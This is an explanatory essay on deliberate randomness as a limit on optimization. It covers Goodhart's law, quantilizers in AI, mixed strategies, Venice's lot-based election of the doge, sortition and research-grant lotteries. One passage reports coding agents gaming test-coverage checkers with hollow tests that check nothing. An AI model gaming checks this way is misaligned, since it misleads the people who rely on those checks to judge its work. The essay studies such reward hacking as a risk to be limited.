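# Deliberate randomness as a limit on optimization: lotteries in institutions and quantilizers in AI

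## What a random choice can do that a best choice cannot

Random selection makes a choice by a chance event, such as a coin toss, a numbered ball or a computer's random number, rather than by anyone's judgement of which option is best. Classical Athens filled ten-member administrative boards by lot, and English-speaking countries still pick twelve-member juries that way. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* (Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, 2013) also lists lotteries for school places, military service and the order of names on a ballot. Filling a public office by lot is called sortition. The chance event in a lottery is called the draw, and the people, proposals or actions it can select are called the pool.

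Some AI researchers have proposed a system that, like an institutional lottery, picks at random among good options instead of taking the one with the highest score. The case for both practices starts from the fact that rankings usually measure something slightly different from what people want. This is a reason to choose at random even when someone can rank the options and would seem to lose by ignoring the ranking.

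### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A basketball club wants good players but knows only how tall the candidates are, so it drafts the tallest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this example of a proxy, a measurable score that a person or system pursues in place of what it really wants. Taller candidates tend to play better, so the rule beats drafting at random. But the club will be disappointed if it expects this trend to hold as strongly among the players it selects. The result depends largely on how hard the club searches. The tallest of ten candidates is probably a decent choice, but the tallest person in the country may well have a medical condition that makes running difficult. This intensity of search is called optimization pressure, and a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest score, applies as much of it as the pool allows.

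The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The errors in the measure determine how bad the collapse gets. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring 10% of options then average 2.48 on the measure and 1.24 on the goal, and the top 1% average 3.77 and 1.88. On average, half of a high score is error, but searching harder still finds better options. This can change when the errors follow a power law, under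 which enormous values are rare but not negligible, and have a thicker tail than the goal. A very high score then comes more often from one huge error than from a good option, and among the top scores the goal falls as the measure rises.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes increasing optimization pressure as keeping an ever smaller top fraction α of the options. As α approaches zero, optimization may stay useful ("benign" Goodhart), become useless ("weak"), or do active harm ("strong"). The outcome gets worse as the tail of the proxy's error gets heavier relative to the goal's. Earlier work mostly assumed that error and goal are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they constructed a case of over-optimization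 with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error. In practice, people who rely on a proxy seldom know what the tail of its error looks like.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the drop in true reward from its peak to its value under full optimization pressure on a proxy reward. If true reward climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the drop is 0.3. Present-day coding agents provide plainer examples. An agent told to maximize test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, can write tests that run every line and check nothing. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports 2,243 agent runs in a category of hollow implementations, which satisfy the automatic checker to a pathological degree.

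That last example is gaming, which means raising the score without raising what the score should measure. Demski and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The "regressional" kind is the mild disappointment in the basketball club example. The "causal" kind is like carrying an umbrella to make it rain, and a random draw can't help there because no umbrella causes rain. In the "extremal" kind, strong selection leads to cases where the old correlation no longer holds, often without warning. In the "adversarial" kind, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. Randomness is most likely to help against the last two.

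### The averaging argument

A short calculation counts against all uses of randomness. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) gives the example of a traveller who can book a short trip with a tight connection or a longer, safer one. She puts the chance of a delay at 20%. The short trip is worth 1 to her if all goes well and 0 if she misses the connection, so its expected value is 0.8. The long trip is worth 0.6 if the short one would have worked and 0.9 if it would have failed (she enjoys having been right), so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. If she lets a fair coin decide, she gets the average of 0.8 and 0.66, which is 0.73. A coin with a different bias gives a different average, but no average of two numbers exceeds the larger one, so she should book the short trip.

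The general form is just as brief. If an agent takes action *a* with probability *r* and action *b* otherwise, the value of this mixture is

V(mixture) = r · V(a) + (1 − r) · V(b),

which cannot be greater than the better of V(a) and V(b). The same holds for any number of actions. This is the Bayesian objection to randomizing, after the school of decision theory in which an agent assigns a probability to every state of the world and picks the action with the highest expected value. A coin is acceptable only between options of exactly equal value, and even there nothing requires it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further and held that for every randomized method there is a non-randomized one that gets better results from the same data, at the price of more thinking.

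*Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) replies that deciding by coin toss has a psychological benefit of its own. Any such benefit would come from the act of tossing, while the averaging argument concerns only the value of the option the coin selects.

Zollman finds a more interesting possible use for randomness when people cannot settle on one probability. Suppose bad weather is coming and the traveller knows only that the chance of delay is between 20% and 70%. One rule is to pick the option with the best worst-case expected value, which is 0.30 for the short trip and 0.66 for the long one. A weighted coin that selects the short trip 3 times in 13 gives her an expected value of about 0.69 at every probability in the range, which is higher than either worst case. But if the coin selects the short trip, her worst case is 0.30 again, and she would like to toss once more. Zollman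 regards this as a serious objection to the whole idea, since she now regrets a choice she approved a moment earlier. It is also a practical warning to anyone who runs a lottery that a draw works only if nobody can repeat it until they like the result.

Limited memory is another exception, and it requires neither vague beliefs nor an opponent. The philosopher Thomas Icard's *Why Be Random?* (2019) argues that an agent with limited memory can gain from randomness even if it reasons perfectly in every other way. His main example, which goes back to work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover around 1970, is a guessing game. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, both equally likely, and the agent watches the tosses and guesses which coin it is. Its memory has only two states, one for each guess. Without randomness, the best it can do is guess "99%" until the first tails and "90%" from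 then on. Since even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, this agent is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly better than chance after 500. If it instead switches back from "90%" to "99%" with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time from a few dozen tosses onwards.

The averaging argument fails here because the randomized agent is not an average of simpler ones. Every two-state agent without randomness ends up near chance, so no mixture of them can reach 77%. Icard's other example is a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. Skipping a sign carries a 10% chance of a fine of 20, and stopping K times causes wear on the car that costs 1.1 to the power K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip 3, for an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who cannot remember how many signs have gone by cannot follow that plan, but can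 skip each sign with 10% probability, for an expected cost of 27.4, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 71 for never stopping.

The gain in the driver's case is small, and Icard acknowledges that most computer scientists believe randomness does not make intractable problems tractable. Still, some evidence for the idea comes from animals. In a 1993 experiment, pigeons received food for pecking left and right in well-balanced sequences. They learned the optimal fixed pattern when it was short, but when it grew to eight pecks, almost all of them switched to pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing.

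Institutions and the AI proposals use random draws mostly for three purposes: to make a result unpredictable to an opponent, to cap the probability that any one option can get, and to keep bad reasons out of a choice. Each applies when a different assumption of the averaging argument fails. Poor memory seldom explains why institutions draw lots, because they keep records.

### An opponent who knows the rule but not the draw

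The weather does not depend on how the traveller books, but an opponent may well adapt to the chooser's rule. The standard example is matching pennies. Ann and Ben each put down a penny at the same time. If the faces match, Ben wins a penny from Ann; if they differ, Ann wins one from Ben. Ben has watched Ann long enough to know how often she shows heads, but he does not know what she will show next.

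| Ann shows heads | Ben's best reply | Ann wins | Ann's average result per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | heads | 0% | −1 penny |
| 70% of the time | heads | 30% | −0.4 pennies |
| 50% of the time | either | 50% | 0 |
| never | tails | 0% | −1 penny |

A fair mixture of "always heads" and "never heads" is worth 0 to Ann, even though each rule alone is worth −1. The formula, which averages the two values, fails because Ben's reply depends on Ann's rule. He can beat either fixed rule every time but has no good reply to the mixture. The mixture protects Ann only because Ben doesn't know the result of the draw. If he could see her coin before putting down his own, she would again lose every round, however fair the toss.

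Game theorists call a rule of this kind a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, when both players show heads half the time, neither can do better by changing. This is called a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game. Icard gives the similar example of a penalty kick, in which the kicker wants to shoot where the goalkeeper does not go. Real kickers and goalkeepers do seem to use mixed strategies.

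A Bayesian would still advise Ann to use everything she knows about Ben to forecast his play, then choose the best reply. If she thinks he will show heads 55% of the time, she should show tails every time and expect to earn a tenth of a penny per round on average, whereas a fair coin would earn her nothing. This advice is sound if she can predict Ben better than he can predict her. Icard describes a 1992 experiment in which people played such games for money. Most of them produced sequences that passed fairly strict tests of randomness. A few did as well or better by spotting patterns and exploiting them, but others who left the random strategy did worse. An institution that publishes its selection rule and then faces thousands of applicants with time to study it is in Ann's position, and should not count on predicting them better than they predict it.

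### Capping the chance of any one option

Even with no opponent and an honest, patient chooser, the scores may contain a few enormous errors. Suppose that, of a thousand plans, the hundred with the highest scores are worth about 8 each on average and the best is worth 10. One more plan has the highest score of all but a true worth of −500, because it does harm that the proxy does not count. A maximizer is certain to choose it. If it pushes one ordinary plan out of the top hundred, a random draw from that hundred chooses it one time in a hundred, and the average result is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 500, or about 2.9. Without the bad plan, the maximizer would get 10 and the draw would average 8, so protection against such errors means giving up two points on average when there are none.

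Demski and Garrabrant compare random choice to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple, without having to trust any particular one. The quantilizer, an AI design, applies this idea by drawing at random from the top-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted source might take. But if most of those top-scoring actions are bad, it will usually pick a bad one.

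Here the Bayesian objection is that a chooser who suspects hidden costs should mark down the suspicious plans and then take the best of what remains. If the chooser knows how the errors arise, this works better than any lottery. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. A score of 11.5 must then come from an option worth 1.5, because a true value of 21.5 is practically impossible. Likewise, a score of −7.5 must come from an option worth 2.5. The informed chooser therefore picks the option that scored −7.5 over the one that scored 11.5.

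Demski and Garrabrant's doubt concerns cases where the chooser's knowledge of the errors is imperfect. A search through a huge number of proposals finds the ones that look best according to the chooser's beliefs, including ones that look good only because of what those beliefs leave out. They think people certainly could not be trusted to foresee the flaws in proposals that a powerful search has selected for looking good to them. If they are right, the averaging argument still holds as arithmetic, but its inputs are least reliable for the option the maximizer picks. That is a reason to avoid picking the top-rated option, but it does not yet show that drawing lots is the best alternative.

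### Keeping bad reasons out

So far we have assumed that the chooser wants the best option. Some officials instead take bribes, favour their relatives or dislike a certain kind of applicant, and the realistic alternative to a lottery is then whatever those officials would pick. *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, by the political theorist Peter Stone (2010), bases its account on this point. Writers usually defend lotteries on the grounds that reasons sometimes run out, that a draw is fair, or that it improves people's incentives. Stone argues that all three defences rest on a single "sanitizing" effect: a lottery decides without using any reasons, so neither bad reasons nor good ones can influence it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes from Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* that a lottery is the proper method when the bad reasons it blocks outweigh the good ones it shuts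 out.

Suppose an honest judge would choose an applicant worth 10, a bribed judge would choose one worth 4, and a lottery would choose one worth 7 on average. The lottery is then better if the chance of a bribed judge is above one half. If the pool contains only strong applicants, so that the lottery averages 9, it is better if that chance is above one in six. Honest screening before the draw therefore makes the case for lotteries much stronger.

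An official who picks arbitrarily among equal candidates can still sell the choice, which a fair draw prevents. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists picking and randomizing as separate ways to decide when reasons fail to single out an option, along with deferring and judging. Delannoi and colleagues describe two political benefits of a fair draw. People who want an office to enrich themselves cannot get it more reliably than anyone else, and no faction can pack a body with its supporters, so rival factions have less to fear from one another. They see the second motive in Venice, which combined lots and votes to elect its head of state, the doge.

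Critics dispute Stone's claim that one effect explains every good use of lotteries. Delannoi and colleagues, including Stone, report that other scholars prefer a list of separate benefits. A reviewer of *The Luck of the Draw* on the blog *Equality by Lot* objects that a large random sample of citizens resembles the population, a benefit that has little to do with keeping reasons out of the decision. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that preventing partiality and giving everyone an equal chance are separate aims, and that a procedure might achieve one without the other. This distinction matters for weighted lotteries, where chances are unequal by design and the influences the lottery was meant to exclude can return through the weights.

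Stone concedes that a lottery protects only the stages of a decision that come before the lottery's result is known. After that, bribers know whom to approach. The blog's reviewer thinks that members of an assembly chosen by lot could be easier to buy than elected ones, because they have no party discipline or re-election to worry about. Delannoi and colleagues would have the winners take office immediately, and would either sequester them or control and monitor who can reach them.

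## Venice's election of the doge

The doge, Venice's head of state, served for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the members of the Great Council, an assembly of male aristocrats, chose him in ten rounds that mixed lots with votes. Venice sequestered the electors during each election. The council had about 480 members when the procedure began and later grew to more than two thousand.

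Earlier methods of choosing the doge had worked badly. *L'elezione del Doge veneziano*, an Italian teaching handout, counts 29 doges between 742 and 1032. Only eight died of natural causes, and one died in battle. Opponents murdered three, blinded four and drove out eight, and five gave up the office to save their lives. A reform of 1178 left the choice to forty electors, who in 1229 split evenly between two candidates. They broke the tie by lot, Jacopo Tiepolo won, and Venice added a forty-first elector. Tiepolo's son Lorenzo was the first doge chosen under the rules of 1268.

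### The ten rounds

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 | – |
| 3 | Vote | a new committee of 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 | – |
| 5 | Vote | a new committee of 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 | – |
| 7 | Vote | a new committee of 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 | – |
| 9 | Vote | the final committee of 41 | 9 of 11 |
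| 10 | Vote | the doge | 25 of 41 |

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, a translated account of the 1268 election, describes the first draw. Officials made a ball of wax for each man present and hid a slip of parchment marked "Lector" (elector) in thirty of them. Each man took a ball, the councillors broke it open in front of everyone, and those without a slip stepped back. The chronicle and the Italian handout both give the round 5 threshold as eight approvals, but most modern accounts give nine.

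Further rules made it harder to pack a committee. *Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules* (Walsh and Xia, 2011) describes how the members of each small committee took turns to nominate. In round 3, four of the nine men named five people each and the other five named four each, and every nominee needed seven approvals. When a man was drawn by lot, his relatives left the pool for that round. Nobody who had served on a committee of nine, eleven or twelve could join the final forty-one.

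The lots hinder bribery at different stages. Before round 1, a briber doesn't know which thirty men will be drawn, so he has to pay much of the council or gamble on a few. Round 2 cuts the thirty to nine, though this draw may have had a more practical purpose. In *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007), the computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann suspect that the Venetians drew twice because thirty balls are easier to mix in an urn than 480. The nine may agree to put a briber's friends on the list of forty, but round 4 keeps only twelve of the forty, chosen by lot. The draws in rounds 6 and 8 weaken deals with the twelve and with the later committee of nine in the same way.

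These safeguards fail once a briber controls seven of the first nine men. Those seven can fill the forty seats with his supporters, and drawing lots no longer protects the election because every later draw can select only from them.

A lottery also could not protect the forty-one electors once everyone knew their names, so they were confined. According to the handout, armed workers from the state shipyard guarded the palace, and no elector could leave the room until there was a new doge. If one elector asked for anything, even a glass of wine, the servants brought one for each of the forty-one, so that no prominent member could use such requests to pressure the others. Each elector wrote down a name, the clerks drew the names in random order, and the first candidate to get 25 approvals won.

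Confinement kept outsiders away but did not stop the electors from manoeuvring among themselves. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an unlikely candidate, went from 17 approvals on the ninth ballot to 26 on the tenth. His supporters had allegedly been voting for a man nobody wanted, which tempted other electors to back Foscari, and then all switched to Foscari at once. He reigned for 34 years, longer than any other doge.

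### What a bribe could buy

Mowbray and Gollmann built a model to find out how many voters an attacker would have to corrupt. The model divides the council into two factions, each loyal to one candidate. A bribed voter joins the attacker's faction before the first draw and stays in it. When a faction has enough votes on a committee, it fills the next committee with its own members. When neither has enough, they share the seats in proportion to their strength. The candidate with a majority of the final forty-one becomes doge.

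They compared this with two simpler rules, a majority vote of the whole council and the random ballot. In the random ballot, every voter puts a name into an urn and a single slip, drawn at random, decides the election.

In a large electorate, the attacker's chance of winning in Venice depends on how many of the nine men left after round 2 are his. If he has corrupted a share q of the voters, that chance is

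P(q) = Σ aᵢ · C(9, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = 9.

Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to pick i men out of nine, so everything after aᵢ is the probability that exactly i of the nine are corrupt. The factor aᵢ is the attacker's chance of winning when he has i of the nine. It is 0 if he has two or fewer, because his opponents then have the seven votes they need to control the rest of the election. It is 1 if he has seven or more. If he has three to six, the outcome depends on the later draws. With 30% of the voters corrupted, the sum is as follows.

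| Corrupt men among the nine | Probability | Attacker's chance from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 46.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 19.55% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 39.29% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 60.71% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 80.45% | 1.7% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.4% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Total | | | 18.5% |

The same calculation for other shares allows a comparison of the three rules.

| Voters corrupted | Majority vote | Random ballot | Venice |
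|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never wins | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | never wins | 30% | 19% |
| 40% | never wins | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | always wins | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | always wins | 80% | 93% |

Compared with a majority vote, lots make bribery less effective for someone who can bribe most of the voters and more effective for someone who can bribe only a minority. For a 90% chance of success, a briber needs just over half the voters under majority rule, about 77% in Venice and 90% under the random ballot. For a 10% chance, the briber still needs just over half under majority rule, but only about 23% in Venice and 10% under the random ballot.

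Any rule that treats the two factions alike involves this trade-off. A briber who has bought 60% of the voters is certain to win under majority rule, but Venice's procedure cuts his chance to 67% by giving the honest 40% a chance of 33%. The procedure works the same way whichever side is honest, so a briber who has bought only 40% of the voters also has a 33% chance. The choice of rule therefore depends on which attacker is more likely. Mowbray and Gollmann had in mind networks of computers that elect a leader from among themselves. These computers often run similar software, so one security hole may give an attacker most of the voters at once. In that case, a lottery is worth using despite the chance it gives an attacker who controls only a minority.

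The lots' greatest benefit may have been that they made bribery harder, which the model leaves out. If the forty-one electors had been known months ahead, a briber would have needed to buy only 25 of them. Because the lots hid their names, he had to choose his targets from the whole council and would have needed about 240 bribes for an even chance of success.

Drawing lots also changes how much each extra bribe is worth. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, considers a direct vote in which a candidate needs four fifths of the votes, and assumes that when neither side has enough, each wins the ensuing negotiation with a probability equal to its share. In an assembly of 100, a faction of 20 then has no chance, because the other 80 can elect their candidate without it, while a faction of 21 can block the majority and wins 21% of the time. A briber therefore gains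 nothing by adding a twentieth supporter but a great deal by adding a twenty-first. When a smaller college drawn by lot does the voting, the chance of winning rises smoothly with the number of supporters, so no single vote is worth so much. Molinari also proves that in a two-stage election where a lot is followed by a vote, a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly. The random ballot gives it exactly that share, so no such election is more favorable to a minority.

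Mowbray and Gollmann also calculate which faction size is best for followers when the winner divides a fixed reward among them. Under majority rule, it is just over half the voters, since each further member only reduces the others' shares. Under Venice's rules, it is 357 of the 480 voters, or about three quarters, so followers have less reason to keep people out.

The lots did not open the office to many families. The 75 doges elected under these rules had only 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297. Only two of the 75 came from the same family as their predecessor, compared with seven of the 43 doges before 1268. But Mowbray and Gollmann attribute that change mainly to an eleventh-century reform that stopped doges from appointing a co-regent to succeed them.

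Venice's long stability is also weak evidence that the lottery kept the peace. Its rival Genoa, which suffered repeated civil wars, adopted partly random selection much later, but it also had stronger clans, and Molinari cites work that blames them for its troubles. She suggests that in a city where clans would not cooperate, rules that forced them to negotiate might even have led to civil war.

### The boy who drew the balls

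Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the election was through the person who drew the lots, because someone who could pick the right ball had no need to bribe hundreds of voters. In their account, an appointed member of the council drew the lots at first. In 1328 the Venetians gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*, presumably because they saw that the council member might cheat. On election day the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's Basilica, and the first boy he saw afterwards became the *balotino*.

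The date is doubtful because, in the chronicle of the 1268 election, a child of eleven already draws the balls from round 4 onwards. If the chronicle is right, the reform of 1328 may have changed how Venice found the boy, or extended his role to all the lots.

Everyone knew where and when the councillor would finish his prayers, so a faction could have trained a boy to favour its members and sent him there to be picked off the street as if he were neutral. Mowbray and Gollmann describe this as a possible attack and do not report that anyone carried it out. They suggest that several councillors should have chosen the meeting place at the last minute, and that members should have been able to object to a boy who seemed biased. The boy also benefited from the job. The youngest councillor commended him to the new doge's protection, and according to History Walks Venice's *Balotin del Doge*, he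 became a ducal notary by right.

With computers, a better remedy is to combine random numbers from several sources so that the result is random if any one of them is. A cheat then has to control every source. Modern draws that rely on a single machine or official have the same weakness as Venice's, and insiders have exploited it.

Athens had come closer to this remedy many centuries earlier. It drew its jurors with a *kleroterion*, a stone slab with columns of slots and a narrow tube down the side. An attendant put the candidates' name tickets into the slots and black and white cubes went into the tube in random order. The cubes came out one at a time, one for each row of tickets. If the cube was white, everyone in that row served, and if it was black, they were all dismissed. To get a friend onto a jury, a cheat would have had to control both the position of the friend's ticket and the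 order of the cubes. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, adds that the Athenians chose even the man who inserted the tickets by lot, so that nobody could keep the job and abuse it.

### Was the complexity for show?

Mowbray and Gollmann found that a simpler seven-round procedure would have given Venice almost the same results. In their version, a lottery reduces the council to nine men, who elect 45, and another lottery reduces these to nine again. The cycle repeats until a final committee of 45 elects the doge. In the two-faction model, an attacker's chances under this version differ from those under the original by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Extra rounds make less and less difference, and adding two more to the original ten would have changed very little.

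Mowbray and Gollmann therefore suspect that much of the complexity was "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for public measures that make people feel safer without making them so. The term is usually an insult, but they see value in the Venetian ritual. By going through it together, the aristocrats showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would obey whoever won. Foreign merchants could also see that the city was likely to stay stable.

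An older explanation, given by the historian Arthur Wolfson in 1899 and quoted by Walsh and Xia, is that the Venetians wanted a system too complicated to corrupt. Walsh and Xia give this idea a modern form by studying elections in which a lottery first decides whose votes will count. For some voting rules, computing whether a candidate's chance of winning exceeds a given level is very hard, even for an attacker who knows every vote. However, they acknowledge that such results concern the worst case. With two factions and one vote per man, the attacker's chance in Venice is the short sum given above, so this kind of complexity would not have protected the city from a simple contest between two factions.

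The calculations make a strong case that the extra rounds were theatre, but in the model nobody changes his mind. In a real election, the extra rounds gave men time to abandon a weak candidate, form alliances or turn on a briber. Mowbray and Gollmann accept that the Venetians may have wanted this. Their simplified version shows that the extra rounds added little protection against bribes paid before the first draw, but not whether they helped against deals made during the election or why the Venetians wanted them.

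### Sortition as a check on corruption

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that lotteries historically served mostly to stop any one faction from capturing public power, and that they often drew from a small and unrepresentative pool. Venice fits this description well. Bagg argues that modern admirers of sortition have misread this history. Many of them want to replace an elected chamber with a random sample of citizens, who they believe would represent the people better.

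Bagg starts from Stone's point that a lottery blocks bad reasons for choosing someone along with good ones, so private interests cannot influence who gets the job. He adds that citizens drawn at random also differ from career officials once they are in office. They return to ordinary life after a week, so private interests cannot tempt them with a well-paid post in industry, and they do not share the habits and blind spots of the political class. A rich company could still try cash or threats, but Bagg thinks these are much easier to police than career incentives.

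Bagg does not conclude that citizens chosen by lot should write laws. The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick warn that such citizens would form factions and trade influence like any other legislators, and that shorter terms would make them depend more on whoever briefs them. Lachlan Umbers expects powerful interests to target the staff who set the agenda and supply the information. Bagg accepts both points. Competent lawmaking takes years of training, and whoever provides the training gains the power that the lottery was supposed to remove.

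His alternative is the citizen oversight jury. Jurors would serve for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials favoured a private company in awarding a defence contract. Each side would have its own advocate, as in a trial, so the jurors would not depend on a supposedly neutral expert. Depending on the design, a verdict of capture could overturn the decision or send it to judges for review. Athens similarly had randomly chosen citizens audit officials leaving office.

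Another critic, Cristina Lafont, doubts that sortition can do much about democracy's current problems. Bagg agrees that juries could not save democracy on their own, but thinks many small checks could add up. The objection he takes most seriously is that every new body with a veto makes reform harder and so favours the status quo. He still thinks such juries are worth trying on balance, though he has no trial results to support this.

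The narrow task Bagg gives juries answers the objections of Landa, Pevnick and Umbers better than a legislature chosen by lot could. But someone would still have to decide which cases reach a jury and how to word the question, and a company that cannot choose the jurors has good reason to try to influence whoever makes those decisions. Bagg would let outside groups bring cases, or send all contracts above a certain value to a jury automatically. The automatic rule seems safer because it leaves fewer decisions to influence. He also argues that lotteries are hard to rig because they are simple and open, which was truer of Venice's wax balls than of the way it found its *balotino*.

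### Do leaders chosen partly by lot overreach less?

Some defenders of lotteries claim that luck also makes leaders humbler. In *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested this with 864 students in Zurich. They took the idea from the University of Basel, which from 1718 drew new professors by lot from a shortlist of up to three to limit the influence of powerful families.

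The students worked in 144 groups of six and answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became leader. In another third, the leader was drawn by lot from all six members, and in the rest, from the three highest scorers. The leader then chose one of four ways to share out money.

| Option | Leader gets | Each follower gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
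| Equal | 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

The hypothesis concerned overconfident leaders, meaning those who thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had. Among these leaders, 11 of the 28 who had won the competition chose one of the two selfish options, compared with 3 of the 25 picked by lot from the shortlist and 6 of the 17 picked by pure lottery. Berger and colleagues also asked 168 other people what a fair split would be. Very few approved of the selfish options under any selection method, so the competition winners were probably not just taking what others thought they had earned.

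The result looks much weaker when all the leaders are counted, not just the overconfident ones. Of the 48 leaders chosen by each method, 15 made selfish choices under competition, 14 under pure lot and 13 under shortlist and lot. Among leaders who were not overconfident, 10 of the 23 chosen by shortlist and lot were selfish, compared with 4 of the 20 chosen by competition. Berger and colleagues mention this pattern but set it aside, because by their definition only overconfident people can show hubris. But followers receive 10 units or 210 depending on the leader's choice, whether or not the leader is overconfident.

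Another problem is that the students estimated their own scores after learning how the leader was chosen and whether they were the leader. Winning a competition may itself raise that estimate. The overconfident leaders under the three methods may therefore be different kinds of people, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of the lot.

Leaders chosen by lot were also less competent. Those chosen by competition had answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for those chosen by shortlist and lot and 11.8 for those chosen by pure lot. In groups of six, a shortlist of three was hardly better than no shortlist. Berger and colleagues also present a formal model in which a well-designed mixture of competition and lot always beats competition alone, but the model assumes what the experiment was meant to test, that any such mixture completely removes the trigger for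 hubris.

The experiment could not show whether competitions attract overconfident people. Fortune (2024) reports a related study in which people who volunteered to be managers did worse than people assigned to the role. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence, especially about social skills. If they are right, drawing leaders by lot from everyone suitable, not just from volunteers, might help even if being chosen at random does not make leaders humbler.

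The experiment resembles Basel's system more than Venice's. Venice used lots to choose electors, but the doge won a vote, so he could still believe that he owed his office to merit. Strict laws also limited his powers.

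## Research grants awarded by lottery

Most research funders choose projects by peer review. Researchers write proposals, other researchers score them, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out, at a point in the ranking called the funding line. The score is a proxy for how good the research will be, and applicants can raise it by writing a better proposal without having a better idea.

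Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a "modified lottery", in which reviewers identify the strongest proposals and a draw decides which of them get funded. Nature published a feature on the practice, *When the best decision is no decision*, on 11 August 2026. 虎嗅网's Chinese account of the feature, *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), reports that the Research on Research Institute in London lists more than a dozen funders that have used or tested partial lotteries, 11 of them since 2022.

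### How far reviewers agree

The Nature feature relies partly on a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to 虎嗅网's summary, 43 reviewers assessed the same 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and hardly agreed.

Other evidence suggests that how well reviewers agree depends on which proposals they compare. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, measured reviewers' reliability on a scale where 1 means full agreement. For junior fellowships, where panels discussed only the middle group of applications, reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. For project grants in mathematics, natural science and engineering, where panels scored all the applications, it was between 0.82 and 0.85. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*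 also reports high agreement in a large European Union programme. Reviewers can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one, but they have much more trouble choosing between two fairly good ones.

In an Australian study, Graves and colleagues used the scores of 2,705 applications to simulate what would have happened with different reviewers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that 59% of the 620 winning applications would sometimes have lost. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) divides the whole set into 9% that always won, 29% that sometimes did and 61% that never did. For that 29%, the choice of reviewers already works like a lottery that nobody designed or checked.

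### Three places to put the draw

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a draw only for proposals that its reviewers cannot separate. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6. A statistical model then estimates the quality of each proposal, allowing for the strictness of each member and for noise, and calculates its expected rank:

ER(i) = 1 + Σ Pr(proposal k is at least as good as proposal i), summed over all other proposals k.

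A proposal's expected rank is 5 if three others are certainly better, two have an even chance of being better and the rest are certainly worse (1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5). The model also gives each proposal a range of ranks that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. Proposals whose range crosses this line are candidates for a draw, and the panel decides whether to hold it.

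Heyard and colleagues tried the method on five fellowship panels from February 2020. In three of them, the line fell in a clear gap, so no draw was needed. In each of the other two, medicine and science and engineering, the method recommended drawing two winners from four proposals. Chance would thus have decided 4 of 32 fellowships. That number is small partly by design, because the method uses a 50% range, which they call a political choice that keeps the random groups small. A wider range would send more proposals into the draw.

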